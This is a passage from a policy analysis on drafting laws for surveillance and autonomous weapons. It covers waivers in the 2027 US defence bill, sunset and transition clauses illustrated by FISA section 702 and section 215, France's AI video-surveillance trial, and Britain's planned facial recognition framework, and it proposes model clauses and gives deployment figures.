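The 2027 act does not appear to have a final text as of early December 2026, so the table can compare only the drafts. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House had allowed votes on 320 amendments, so the passed version may differ from the committee's. In the Senate, a motion to begin debate won 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 it needed.

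Senators moved to take up the bill again on 27 July, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists no compromise text. Delay is common. On average, Congress has enacted the defence act 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October.

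Until an act passes, the Pentagon can rewrite the directive under the June memorandum and base lawful-use contracts on existing law. A compromise that follows the House draft would largely confirm this arrangement, because the department would still write the standard. One that follows the Senate draft would set a minimum standard in law, and the dispute would then be over the waiver.

### Close the waiver question

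The Senate draft does not mention the directive's waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether the waiver would survive. On one view, it would lapse, because an official cannot set aside a statute unless the statute allows it. But the draft also writes the existing review process into law, and Pentagon lawyers could argue that the waiver is part of that process. Those lawyers would decide the question first, probably in a classified opinion.

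A drafter who wants no waivers can write, "No official may waive a requirement of this section." That is the clearest rule, but in a war it might keep a useful defensive weapon from troops who urgently need it. A narrower ban could read, "The Deputy Secretary may waive the senior review for one named weapon system, for no more than 90 days, if delay would endanger members of the armed forces. No official may waive the legal review, the requirement for a means of ending an attack, or the duty to keep records. A second waiver for the same system requires a completed review." The 90-day limit gives the department time to complete the review it skipped.

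Notice of a waiver should come before the first use where possible. Section 1209 of the Senate draft already includes a similar rule on another subject. It would require the Pentagon to assess the effect on NATO's defences at least 120 days before reducing American forces in a member country, except in emergencies. Congress can also enforce a reporting duty without a lawsuit by restricting travel money. Section 355 would limit the Air Force secretary's travel money until Congress receives a briefing on a laboratory project, and a bill could likewise withhold some of the deputy secretary's travel budget while a waiver notice is overdue. Defence bills also repeal old reporting duties in bulk, as section 1073 of the Senate draft does, so a committee should check each year that the reports on autonomous weapons are not among those being repealed.

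The draft also contains a model for a non-authorization clause. Section 1211, on aid to Lebanon's army, states that nothing in it is a specific authorization to send American forces into hostilities. An equivalent clause for autonomous weapons would read, "Nothing in this section authorizes a weapon or a use of force that was not lawful before its enactment, or approves any weapon system." A government lawyer would then find it harder to argue that Congress had approved everything that meets the listed conditions.

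Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit them. That would guard against outdated requirements. But the weapons do not depend on the statute, so if Congress let it lapse, they would stay in service without its limits.

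## Make the end date end the power

An end date restrains an agency only if the agency's activity would be unlawful without the expiring provision. The rules on autonomous weapons don't work this way. For powers that do, a sunset clause ends the power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then need a majority to keep the power, whereas opponents of a permanent power need one to repeal it. Critics can also ask for changes in return for their votes to renew.

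That advantage disappears if legislators renew the power out of habit, if they widen it in the bill that renews it, or if a transition clause lets the activity continue long after the end date. All three have happened with section 702, which lets American intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies.

### Seven renewals of section 702

Congress has renewed section 702 seven times since 2008, and five of those renewals changed only the date.

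| Law | New end date | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| FISA Amendments Act, July 2008 | 31 December 2012 | Created section 702 |
| Renewal, December 2012 | 31 December 2017 | None |
| Stopgap spending act, December 2017 | 19 January 2018 | None |
| Renewal, January 2018 | 31 December 2023 | First detailed rules on FBI searches |
| Defence act, December 2023 | 19 April 2024 | None |
| Renewal, April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Wider in some respects, stricter in others |
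| Extension, 18 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | None |
| Extension, late April 2026 | 12 June 2026 | None |

Three of the deadlines fell on New Year's Eve, which left little time for debate. Twice Congress put the extension into a bill it had to pass anyway. Citizens for Renewing America's *FISA Section 702* describes the second time, when the extension was in the defence act for 2024 and voting against it meant voting against the whole defence bill. *Letting FISA 702 Lapse Will Not "Place Our National Security In Peril"*, by Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, argues that officials rush to warn Congress of danger before every deadline, and that Congress has often been "stampeded" into renewal without reform.

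The record is somewhat mixed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), Congress has generally used renewals to amend the section. The January 2018 renewal also barred the agencies from collecting messages that merely mention a target, unless officials gave Congress 30 days' notice or faced an emergency. Without a deadline, Congress might have made neither change.

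### What the 2024 renewal widened and tightened

The 2024 Act changed which companies the government can order to help. Previously it could order help only from companies that provided communications or remote computing services, or from communications providers with access to people's messages. The Act added any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. Read literally, that could cover the owner of an office building with a server room or a contractor who maintains the routers. The Act exempts hotels and similar public accommodation, homes, community facilities and restaurants.

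In its *Explanatory Statement on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024), published in the Congressional Record, the Senate Intelligence Committee called this change in wording a "technical modification" to keep up with new technology. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Congress that it reached a "dizzying range" of American companies and organizations (Goitein, 2026). Both descriptions can be true, because a small change in wording can bring in many companies. The government still may not target Americans, but equipment in an American office is more likely to carry Americans' messages. The committee published its statement 12 days after the Act became law, and courts give little weight to explanations that come after a vote, so if the committee wanted a narrow reading, it needed to put one in the text.

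The Act also extended the definition of foreign intelligence to the international trade in drugs that cause overdose deaths, which gave officials new grounds for choosing targets. And it required procedures that let agencies search collected messages to vet any foreigner being processed for travel to the United States. The executive branch had previously believed it could not use the data solely for vetting.

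Congress also added restrictions. It wrote the FBI's internal approval requirements into law and prohibited most searches that seek only evidence of a crime. It removed the exceptions from its earlier ban on collecting messages that merely mention a target. The FISA court must normally appoint an outside adviser when it reviews the yearly procedures, and congressional leaders may attend its hearings.

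One of the new safeguards had its own end date. The FBI had to audit every search for an American's data within 180 days, but the Congressional Research Service explains that this duty would end two years after enactment, or when the attorney general certified that the bureau had its own auditing process. The two extensions of April 2026, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 8322* (2026) and U.S. Congress' *S. 4465* (2026), moved the end date for section 702 but not the one for the audits. The FBI may therefore not have been required to do these audits since April, while its searches continued.

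Supporters of the Act pointed to its 56 changes. Asked in April 2026 what good they had done, Goitein told CyberScoop, "I don't think we know," and the site reported that it was also hard to tell whether the feared expansion had happened. Secrecy makes it hard to judge a renewal before the next deadline, so a drafter should require publication of the figures legislators will need. For the provider definition, those would include the number and type of companies that received orders for the first time.

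### 2026: two extensions and a lapse

The 2024 renewal lasted two years. Earlier cycles had lasted more than five, according to Marquis (2025) in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*. By April 2026 Congress had not agreed on a successor. The main dispute was whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected messages for information about Americans. A federal judge had ruled in February 2025 that it generally does, but admitted the evidence in that case because agents had acted in good faith. FBI officials reply that agents usually run such searches early in an investigation, before they could show a judge probable cause.

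Congress first agreed to a ten-day extension, which President Trump signed on 18 April (Kim (2026), in *Trump Signs FISA Extension Bill Into Law, White House Says*). On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal. To win over critics in his own party, Speaker Mike Johnson had attached an unrelated ban on a digital dollar, which the Senate's Republican leader had said the Senate would not accept (McDaniel (2026)). The renewal stalled in the Senate, and Congress moved the end date to 12 June instead.

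Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, let that second extension through on the condition that the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee ask the administration to declassify the FISA court's March ruling on section 702, according to The Washington Times (2026). Their letter asked for publication within 15 days, but the ruling was still secret in early December. The law's expiration date had helped Wyden get the letter sent but had not gotten the ruling released.

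In June the argument turned to who would run the programme. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting director of national intelligence, and even Democrats who support section 702 refused to extend it under him. On 5 June seven Republicans joined the Democrats in blocking a Senate vote on an extension, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected an extension to 2 July by 218 votes to 198, with seven Democrats in favour and 19 Republicans against, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called it a "show vote". He had a point, because Republican leaders used a procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Record, but the bill did not win even a simple majority.

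Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June.

### Why collection did not stop

The FISA court approves the programme for up to a year at a time, and did so in March 2026, about a month before section 702 was due to expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under a transition clause in the 2008 Act, any "order, authorization, or directive" issued under section 702 stays in force until its own expiry date. The statute ended in June, but the court's approval runs to 17 March 2027, 278 days later.

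Officials choose the targets themselves under such an approval, so they can presumably add new ones during that time. It is less clear whether they can serve a directive on a company that had none before June, because the clause preserves directives already issued.

Some legislators doubted that companies would keep complying. Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, said the law that shields companies from lawsuits would disappear. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, said the theory that the programme could continue had "never been tested in court". According to the Congressional Research Service, however, the transition clause keeps the protection from lawsuits in force, and the FISA court can still order a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. In 2008 the court considered similar wording in the expired Protect America Act and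 held that orders issued before the expiry still bound a company. The Brennan Center therefore calls the law settled. Himes is right only in that no court is known to have ruled on the 2026 lapse.

Congress could have shortened the transition in April 2026, but H.R. 8322 only edited the clause to follow whatever end date applied and left its effect unchanged. An agency can therefore obtain a new approval shortly before any deadline and continue under it for most of another year.

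The lapse also removed protections. The Congressional Research Service notes that the expiring part of FISA contained sections 702 to 705, including the 2008 rule that officials need a judge's order to target Americans abroad. The attorney general's approval is presumably enough again for new surveillance carried out abroad. The limits on face searches by Virginia's State Police similarly ended when the agency's permission expired.

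A president could also try to replace an expired statute with an order. On 6 June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. FISA's exclusivity clause, which did not expire, would be a legal obstacle to such an order for any surveillance FISA covers. Without that clause, the sunset could have returned the country to something like President Bush's secret programme.

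### Where renewal stands in December 2026

Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported in July that urgency faded once it became clear that collection would continue. Trump had said he would not approve a renewal without an unrelated bill on voter identification.

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew section 702 before January because "it's going to be a very different 702" afterwards, according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence act. In a letter of 12 November, more than 25 civil society groups opposed this and called for a warrant requirement and a ban on buying Americans' data from brokers. Wyden told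 Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform.

As of early December, Congress has not restored section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that by mid-November negotiators had not settled whether the defence act would include it. If nothing passes by 17 March, the government will generally have to go back to getting an individual FISA order for each target.

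### Section 215: a sunset that worked, mostly

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, once the basis for the bulk collection of telephone records, shows that a power can end when its date arrives. Congress set an end date in 2001, postponed it several times, and finally settled on 15 March 2020. The House passed a renewal that month. In May the Senate passed a version that strengthened the role of outside advisers in the FISA court. An amendment to bar warrantless collection of people's web browsing and search records fell one vote short of the 60 it needed.

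The Justice Department objected to the Senate's changes, Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped the bill. Congress has not revived section 215. The FBI reverted to a narrower 1998 rule, which covers only the records of transport carriers, hotels, storage companies and vehicle rental firms. It now rarely applies to the court for business records, although much of the decline came before section 215 expired.

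But section 215 also has a transition clause with no final date. The clause keeps section 215 in effect for any foreign intelligence investigation that began before the expiry, and for offences that began or occurred before it. An investigation of a terrorist group or a foreign spy service can stay open for decades. The small number of applications suggests that the FBI rarely uses this exception, but nothing in the clause limits its use.

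### France: an experiment the government keeps trying to extend

In May 2023 the French parliament authorized AI analysis of video from cameras and drones at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. The government cited the 2024 Paris Olympics to justify the law, but the permission ran until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games. The software could look for eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires, falls and dangerous crowding. The law described this as an experiment and required an independent committee to evaluate it.

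Christian Vigouroux, a veteran of France's highest administrative court, chaired the committee. Its report, which reached the government in January 2025, said the software's performance depended heavily on the operator, the camera and the setting. The software did fairly well at detecting people or vehicles that entered a closed area or moved against the flow. It did worse at detecting people who had fallen and at detecting fires, which it confused with headlights and lit signs. At the national railway, 62 percent of 270 alerts were false, and staff found only 21 alerts useful.

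Ministers had made up their minds before the committee reported. In September 2024 the head of the Paris police, Laurent Nuñez, assessed the experiment positively, and in October the prime minister, Michel Barnier, promised to extend the method to general use. His government fell before it could do so. In February 2025, weeks after the committee's report, the next government added an extension into 2027 to a bill on transport security. Parliament passed it in March. On 24 April the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it had no link to the bill as first introduced. The permission had expired on 31 March, so the ruling left the police without a legal basis for using the software.

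The government then put the extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. The Senate passed the bill in June 2025, with the extension ending on 31 December 2027, more than three years after the Paris Games. Supporters could reasonably argue that a few months was too short a test for software that was still improving. That would justify another trial of the functions that worked, but not keeping fire and abandoned-object detection, which had produced weak results.

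France's constitution stops legislators from adding unrelated provisions to a bill, so the government could not put the extension in a transport law. The US Congress has no comparable rule, and section 702 may return inside a defence act.

### Are sunsets worth the trouble?

The main argument for a sunset is that legislators seldom reopen a permanent power to narrow it. The deadlines on section 702 led to the 2024 safeguards and gave the FBI a reason to clean up its searches before the vote. The approaching expiry of section 215 in June 2015 also pushed Congress to ban bulk collection of telephone records, and the section's final expiry in 2020 removed the broader power.

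Critics say deadlines create emergencies, which favour whoever can warn most credibly of danger. Before the June lapse, Cotton and Grassley told the administration to prepare for "a potential significant gap in foreign intelligence collection", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warning that losing section 702 would increase the risk to American forces. Legislators who hear such warnings days before a deadline can hardly check them. Deadlines also attract bargaining over unrelated matters, such as the digital dollar and the voter identification bill.

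Both arguments have force, but powers can also expand without a sunset. The wiretap law of 1968 has no end date, and Congress still lengthened its list of offences for decades. The better response to the emergency problem is to remove the sudden loss of power that makes the warnings persuasive. The transition clause did this in June, because members could vote against an extension without stopping collection. But 278 days is long enough to remove most of the pressure for reform too, and an agency that can add targets throughout that time has little reason to accept reform.

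Very short extensions prolong a power without leaving enough time to improve the law. Congress faced three deadlines between 20 April and 12 June, and none of the votes produced a safeguard. A term of three to five years that ends in the middle of a legislative session gives people time to collect evidence and legislators time to debate it.

### A clause that closes the gaps

Suppose a bill bans live facial recognition in section 3 and lets police use it for a few purposes in section 4. The drafter could write:

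1. Section 4 ends on 31 March 2030, and so does every approval given under it, whatever date the approval states.
2. For 60 days after that date, police may continue a search for a person whom an approval already names. They may not add a person, a place or a supplier.
3. Sections 5 to 12, on records, audits, deletion and remedies, do not expire.
4. When section 4 ends, the ban in section 3 applies to every use it permitted, despite any other law or executive order.
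5. The inspector shall publish an evaluation by 31 March 2029, with the number of searches, correct matches, false matches and arrests for each purpose. If the inspector has not published it by 30 September 2029, section 4 ends on that date.
6. An Act that extends section 4 preserves only the purposes, agencies and suppliers that the section covered the day before. An addition requires a separate Act.

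The first two paragraphs would have ended section 702 collection in August 2026 instead of March 2027. Sixty days should be enough to finish an urgent search or apply for an ordinary warrant, and a legislature that wants more time can lengthen the period without allowing new targets. Paragraph 3 keeps the rules on Americans abroad, and paragraph 4 prevents an executive order from replacing the statute.

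Paragraph 5 guards against renewal out of habit. Legislators would have the evidence, broken down by purpose, a year before the vote, so they could drop the purposes that had not worked. The early end date gives the police a reason to supply the inspector with data. But it also means a government could end a power it disliked by understaffing the inspector, or a slow inspector could end a useful one by accident.

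The last paragraph is the weakest, since a later legislature can override it in the same bill that widens the power. But the sponsors would have to set the rule aside in the text, which would make the widening conspicuous. A chamber can reinforce the paragraph through its rules of procedure by letting any member object to an extension that contains new powers or is part of a bill on another subject.

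## Work through a live proposal, the British facial recognition framework

Britain's government is preparing a law on police use of facial recognition, so a drafter can apply these questions to a real proposal before Parliament votes. The Home Office, the interior ministry, published its plans on 4 November 2026 and intends to include them in a Police Reform Bill. It had not introduced the bill by 17 November, and no text appears to be public in early December, so some of the questions can't be answered yet.

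### What police may already do

No statute deals specifically with facial recognition, according to *Police use of facial recognition technology*, a guide by the human rights group Liberty. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, say police get their power to use it from the common law, the rules developed by judges. Under the common law, police have a duty to prevent and detect crime, and may make reasonable use of people's images for that purpose. They need a statute for physically intrusive methods such as taking fingerprints, but the High Court held in 2019 that live facial recognition is not physically intrusive.

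Ed Bridges, the claimant in the 2019 case against South Wales Police, took it to the Court of Appeal. In 2020 the appeal judges left the common-law power in place but found that the force's rules gave officers more discretion than the European Convention on Human Rights allows. The rules did not settle where police could use the cameras or who could go on a watchlist, the set of faces that the software looks for. One watchlist category was "other persons where intelligence is required".

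Police forces could learn from the ruling what better rules would need, much as they could from *Malone* for telephone tapping. In September 2024 the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, adopted a policy that permits live facial recognition for three purposes: policing "hotspots" for crime or missing people, protecting public events and critical infrastructure, and finding someone whom specific intelligence places at a location. To identify crime hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rise in its crime rate, is in the top quarter for the local command area. Because either measure is enough, between a quarter and half of the hexagons will always qualify, however low crime falls.

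The watchlist for a crime hotspot may include anyone "wanted by the courts" and people whom police suspect of the main offences there, which can range from terrorism to theft. A senior officer must find each deployment proportionate. The software deletes a passer-by's biometric data at once if it finds no match, and police normally delete the watchlist within 24 hours.

Judges Holgate and Farbey upheld this policy in April 2026. The claimants were Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker whom officers stopped in 2024 after the system matched him with his brother, and Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch. They argued only that the policy was too vague, so the judges did not decide whether scanning crowds is necessary or proportionate. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) adds that the ruling left open how the policy applies to permanent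 cameras and barely addressed discrimination. Thompson intends to appeal.

The Met's use of facial recognition is lawful for now, but the court examined only that force's policy. In August, eight groups including Liberty and Big Brother Watch asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt a planned roll-out, according to *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police* (Collings, 2026).

### Faces, alerts and arrests

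Police record very few false alerts, but the number of arrests varies widely from place to place.

| Force and period | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 | About 3,100 |
| Met, fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 | About 2,700 |
| Greater Manchester, six deployments, 12 December 2025 to 9 January 2026 | 116,308 | 0 | 14 | About 8,300 |
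| British Transport Police, trial at London stations | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 | No arrests |

These figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025); the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*; Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*; the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026); Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026); and Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). The station trial cost £320,000. The Metropolitan Police's more recent *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024.

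A correct alert often leads to no arrest. In the six Manchester deployments, the software produced 55 alerts, and police confirmed 52 of them as correct. Of those 52, police made an arrest in 14 cases, recorded another outcome in 25 and took no action in 13.

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Even with so few alerts, an imbalance this large would be unlikely if the system were equally likely to misidentify anyone, unless nearly half of the people who passed the cameras were Black. The make-up of the watchlists might also explain the imbalance, because a passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on a list that contains many people of the same ethnicity.

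The Home Office also credits the Croydon cameras with a 10.5 percent fall in crime compared with the year before. That comparison is weak, because police chose Croydon partly for its high crime rate, and unusually high crime rates often fall without any new measure.

### What the government proposes

In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the Home Office promises a statute with "specific powers and obligations" for police and other public bodies. A new independent body would take over the existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards. Police would have to follow a statutory code of practice, and a separate code would cover businesses that use facial recognition against crime. The law would apply in England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

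Ministers openly want police to use facial recognition more. When the consultation opened in December 2025, the policing minister wrote that the government wanted to "support its adoption with a clearer legal framework" (Jones, 2025, *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement*). The government has also spent £11 million to triple the number of vans that carry the cameras.

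| Question | Answer | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the practice lawful before the bill? | Yes for the Met's current policy; not yet known for fixed cameras and other forces | The April 2026 ruling |
| Does the proposal permit the technology? | Yes | "specific powers and obligations" |
| Does it keep a programme already running? | Yes | The government is paying for more vans |
| Does it reach beyond current uses? | Yes | "supporting adoption of emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies" |
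| Does it close the list of purposes? | Not yet known | It covers law enforcement and some safeguarding work, but the bill must define both |
| Do its duties create new capability or legal cover? | Not yet known | The content of the code for businesses |
| Must someone outside the force approve a use? | Not yet known | The announcement describes a watchdog that acts after a breach |
| Does a breach have consequences? | Yes, in "extreme cases" | The watchdog could seek a court injunction |
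| Is the standard precise enough to test? | No | "intelligence led and proportionate" |
| Does the power end on a set date? | Not yet known | The announcement mentions no end date |

### What the new powers would add

Police do not need the bill to keep using vans in London, so the "specific powers" would matter most for other uses. They could cover fixed cameras and technologies that no court has examined, and extend to public bodies that have no common-law duty to prevent crime. They would also be harder to challenge. A British court can rule a police policy unlawful, as one did in 2020, but it can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention, which leaves the Act in force.

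Police are meanwhile expanding their use of facial recognition. On 20 November, Big Brother Watch (2026) objected to a Met trial in which 100 officers carry handheld devices that scan a person's face on the spot. By the time Parliament debates the bill, ministers may be able to present handheld scanning as an existing practice that needs rules.

Extending the framework to other public bodies could limit or expand their use of facial recognition. In January the Green MP Siân Berry asked the Home Secretary whether the law would be narrow enough to outlaw other uses, or so narrow that it left councils and the Border Force unregulated (Parallel Parliament, *Police Reform White Paper Debate*, 2026). The legal reform group JUSTICE (2026) wants the framework to cover all public bodies that enforce the law, including the tax and benefits departments. A drafter can meet both concerns by applying the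 duties to every public body and the permission only to police.

Which databases police may search is also an open question. The Home Office's *Options assessment* covers when access to images on government databases might be justified. Greenberg's *Police Could Use Driving License Data for Facial Recognition in New Bill* reports that Liberty had warned that a different bill, on crime and policing, could open driving-licence photographs to facial recognition. This would be function creep on a national scale, because most people in that database gave their photograph in order to drive.

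### A standard that police could nearly always meet

The Home Office says "intelligence led and proportionate" means that police would use the technology only when officers believe wanted people "could be present in an area". With about 9,000 people on a watchlist, as in central Manchester, a wanted person could be present on almost any busy street. The trial at London stations would probably have met this standard, although it led to no arrests.

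The Met's policy is stricter, since it requires a hotspot, a protected event or site, or intelligence that a particular person is likely to be there. If the statute contained only the looser wording, the Met could relax its policy without breaching the Act, though the Convention would still apply and the code may add detail. The Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November (*New inquiry*, 2026) and could ask the Home Office which past deployments the new rule would have prevented.

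### Support, questions and objections

The official who oversees police use of biometrics, William Webster, supports the plan. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) calls for primary legislation with a clear legal basis and welcomes the proposed compliance powers. He also wants Parliament to be able to add technologies later. But he lists seven questions that the government has not answered:

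- Which safeguards will be in the Act, and which in the code?
- How will the law measure necessity and proportionality?
- Who will decide whether a technology works and is acceptable?
- What will meaningful oversight involve in practice?
- How will national standards develop?
- Who will make businesses comply, and how?
- Will the new body have enough resources?

The first matters most to a drafter, because a government can usually change a code more easily than an Act. One answer is an amendment to the crime and policing bill, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Until both Houses of Parliament approve a code, the amendment would bar live facial recognition at protests on which police have imposed conditions.

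Liberty and Big Brother Watch object that police have expanded the technology without a specific law. In its reply to the consultation, Big Brother Watch (2026) called a legal framework necessary and urgent. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* goes further, proposing to prohibit the technology in most cases. But a statute that mostly follows current practice would give police the legal backing the groups say is missing. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, has the opposite concern and urged Parliament not to "over-regulate" the technology.

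### An invented clause that fails

Suppose the bill contained this clause:

"A relevant authority may use facial recognition or similar technology in public places where an authorising officer considers it appropriate for preventing or detecting crime, protecting the public, or any other law enforcement purpose. The authority shall have regard to the code of practice. The Secretary of State may by regulations add technologies and authorities to this section. Nothing in this section affects any other power to use such technology. A breach of the code does not itself make anyone liable to legal proceedings."

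It grants a power to undefined bodies, leaves the test to an officer of the same force and lets a minister extend it. Its savings clause means that police who cannot meet even these terms can fall back on the common law. The last sentence resembles the rule for Britain's existing surveillance camera code. A redraft could read:

1. No public body may use software to identify people in a public place, in real time, from their faces, voices or movements, whatever other power it has. The only exception is a police force that uses facial recognition in accordance with paragraphs 2 and 3.
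2. The force must be looking for a person whom it reasonably suspects of an offence in the Schedule, whom a court has ordered it to arrest for such an offence, or whom it believes to be missing and in danger. It may not use images from passport or driving-licence records. Only an Act may widen this paragraph.
3. A judicial commissioner must approve the place, the hours and the watchlist in advance. In an emergency the force may start once it has applied, but must stop and delete the data if it has no approval within 12 hours.
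4. An officer who stops someone because of an alert must tell them so. Anyone whom a force stops in breach of this section may recover £1,000 from it without proving further harm.
5. This section creates no power, and makes lawful no use that would be unlawful without it.
6. The exception in paragraph 1 ends on 31 December 2030. The ban does not.

### What each change would cost the police

**Exclusivity.** The phrase "whatever other power it has" in paragraph 1 stops police from relying on the common law instead. It covers only powers because "any other law" might displace data protection rules, which the ICO wants to keep central (*Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, 2026). Police would have to end the handheld trial if the devices compare faces on the spot without a commissioner's approval. Searches of recorded footage would need a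 separate section.

**Closed list.** Paragraph 2 would end some uses that produce arrests. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their restrictions. Under the redraft, police could look only for people they already suspected of a listed offence or had a court order to arrest. They would also lose access to driving-licence photographs, which might help them find a suspect they had never photographed.

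The bill should require police to get approval for each deployment from the judicial commissioners, who already approve intelligence warrants, and should fund a lawyer to argue against the applications. At its pace of six deployments in about four weeks, Greater Manchester would make roughly 75 applications a year. Police would lose some flexibility, since they could not move a van to a new street on the day without applying again.

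**Remedy.** The payment covers only people officers stop. If everyone on an unlawful watchlist could claim £1,000, a single deployment in central Manchester could cost about £9 million, and the force's lawyers would probably advise against using facial recognition at all. Gikay (2026) proposes a single route for complaints and redress, so that people would not have to sue. A false match would not by itself entitle anyone to payment, so Thompson would have had to show that police had broken the rules.

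**Non-authorization.** Paragraph 5 is possible because the common law already gives police the power to use live facial recognition, so the Act can consist entirely of limits. Precise limits would still help police show that their use is "in accordance with the law". But police could not argue that Parliament had approved the technology, and people could still challenge a deployment as disproportionate. If a higher court later ruled that the common law did not give police enough power, they would have to ask Parliament for it.

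With an end date, police forces would have to buy vans without knowing whether they could use them after 2030, so they might buy fewer or press for an early renewal.

### How a higher offence threshold would change use

The effect of the redraft depends heavily on the Schedule. The minister, Sarah Jones, said she would not expect police to use the technology over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. But the Met's category of people "wanted by the courts" has no minimum offence. That group accounted for 549 of the 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. A threshold for suspects alone would therefore not apply to at least 57 percent of those arrests, so paragraph 2 also applies the Schedule to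 court orders.

A threshold based on maximum sentences would not exclude much either. Theft carries up to seven years in England and Wales, so even shoplifting could pass a four-year test. The Schedule should name the offences instead.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of what a stricter Schedule would do, on these assumptions:

- Either a half or a quarter of current arrests would still qualify. The quarter is roughly the share that involved violence against women and girls, and the half is a guess.
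- The share is the same at every location.
- Police care only about arrests, and not about deterrence or missing people.
- Arrests rise in proportion to the number of faces scanned.
- The six Manchester deployments, which produced 1, 0, 6, 3, 3 and 1 arrests, are typical, and police can predict such numbers in advance.

The result depends on how police respond.

| Police response | Half of arrests qualify | A quarter qualify |
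|---|---|---|
| Keep every deployment | The Met still scans 3 million faces a year and makes about 480 arrests | The Met still scans 3 million faces and makes about 240 arrests |
| Deploy only where they expect at least one arrest | Manchester deployments fall from five to three | Manchester deployments fall from five to one |
| Try to keep making 962 arrests | The Met scans about 6 million faces | The Met scans about 12 million faces |

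The second row starts at five because one deployment produced no arrests even under the current rules. Six deployments are too few for a reliable percentage, but the direction is clear. The outcome in the third row is the least likely because the Met would need many more vans and officers, though the government is already paying for more vans.

If each comparison between a passing face and a face on the watchlist counts as a search, a stricter Schedule would reduce searches even with the same deployments. In central Manchester on 9 January, the software compared 10,103 faces with 9,361 people on the watchlist, or about 95 million comparisons. Halving the watchlist would halve that number, and probably the risk of a false alert, but the cameras would still scan everyone who walked past.

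A threshold therefore limits whom police look for, but not how many people they scan. The commissioner has to limit that number when approving the place and hours. The bill could help by requiring each application to state how many faces police scanned and how many arrests they made when they last used facial recognition at the same place.
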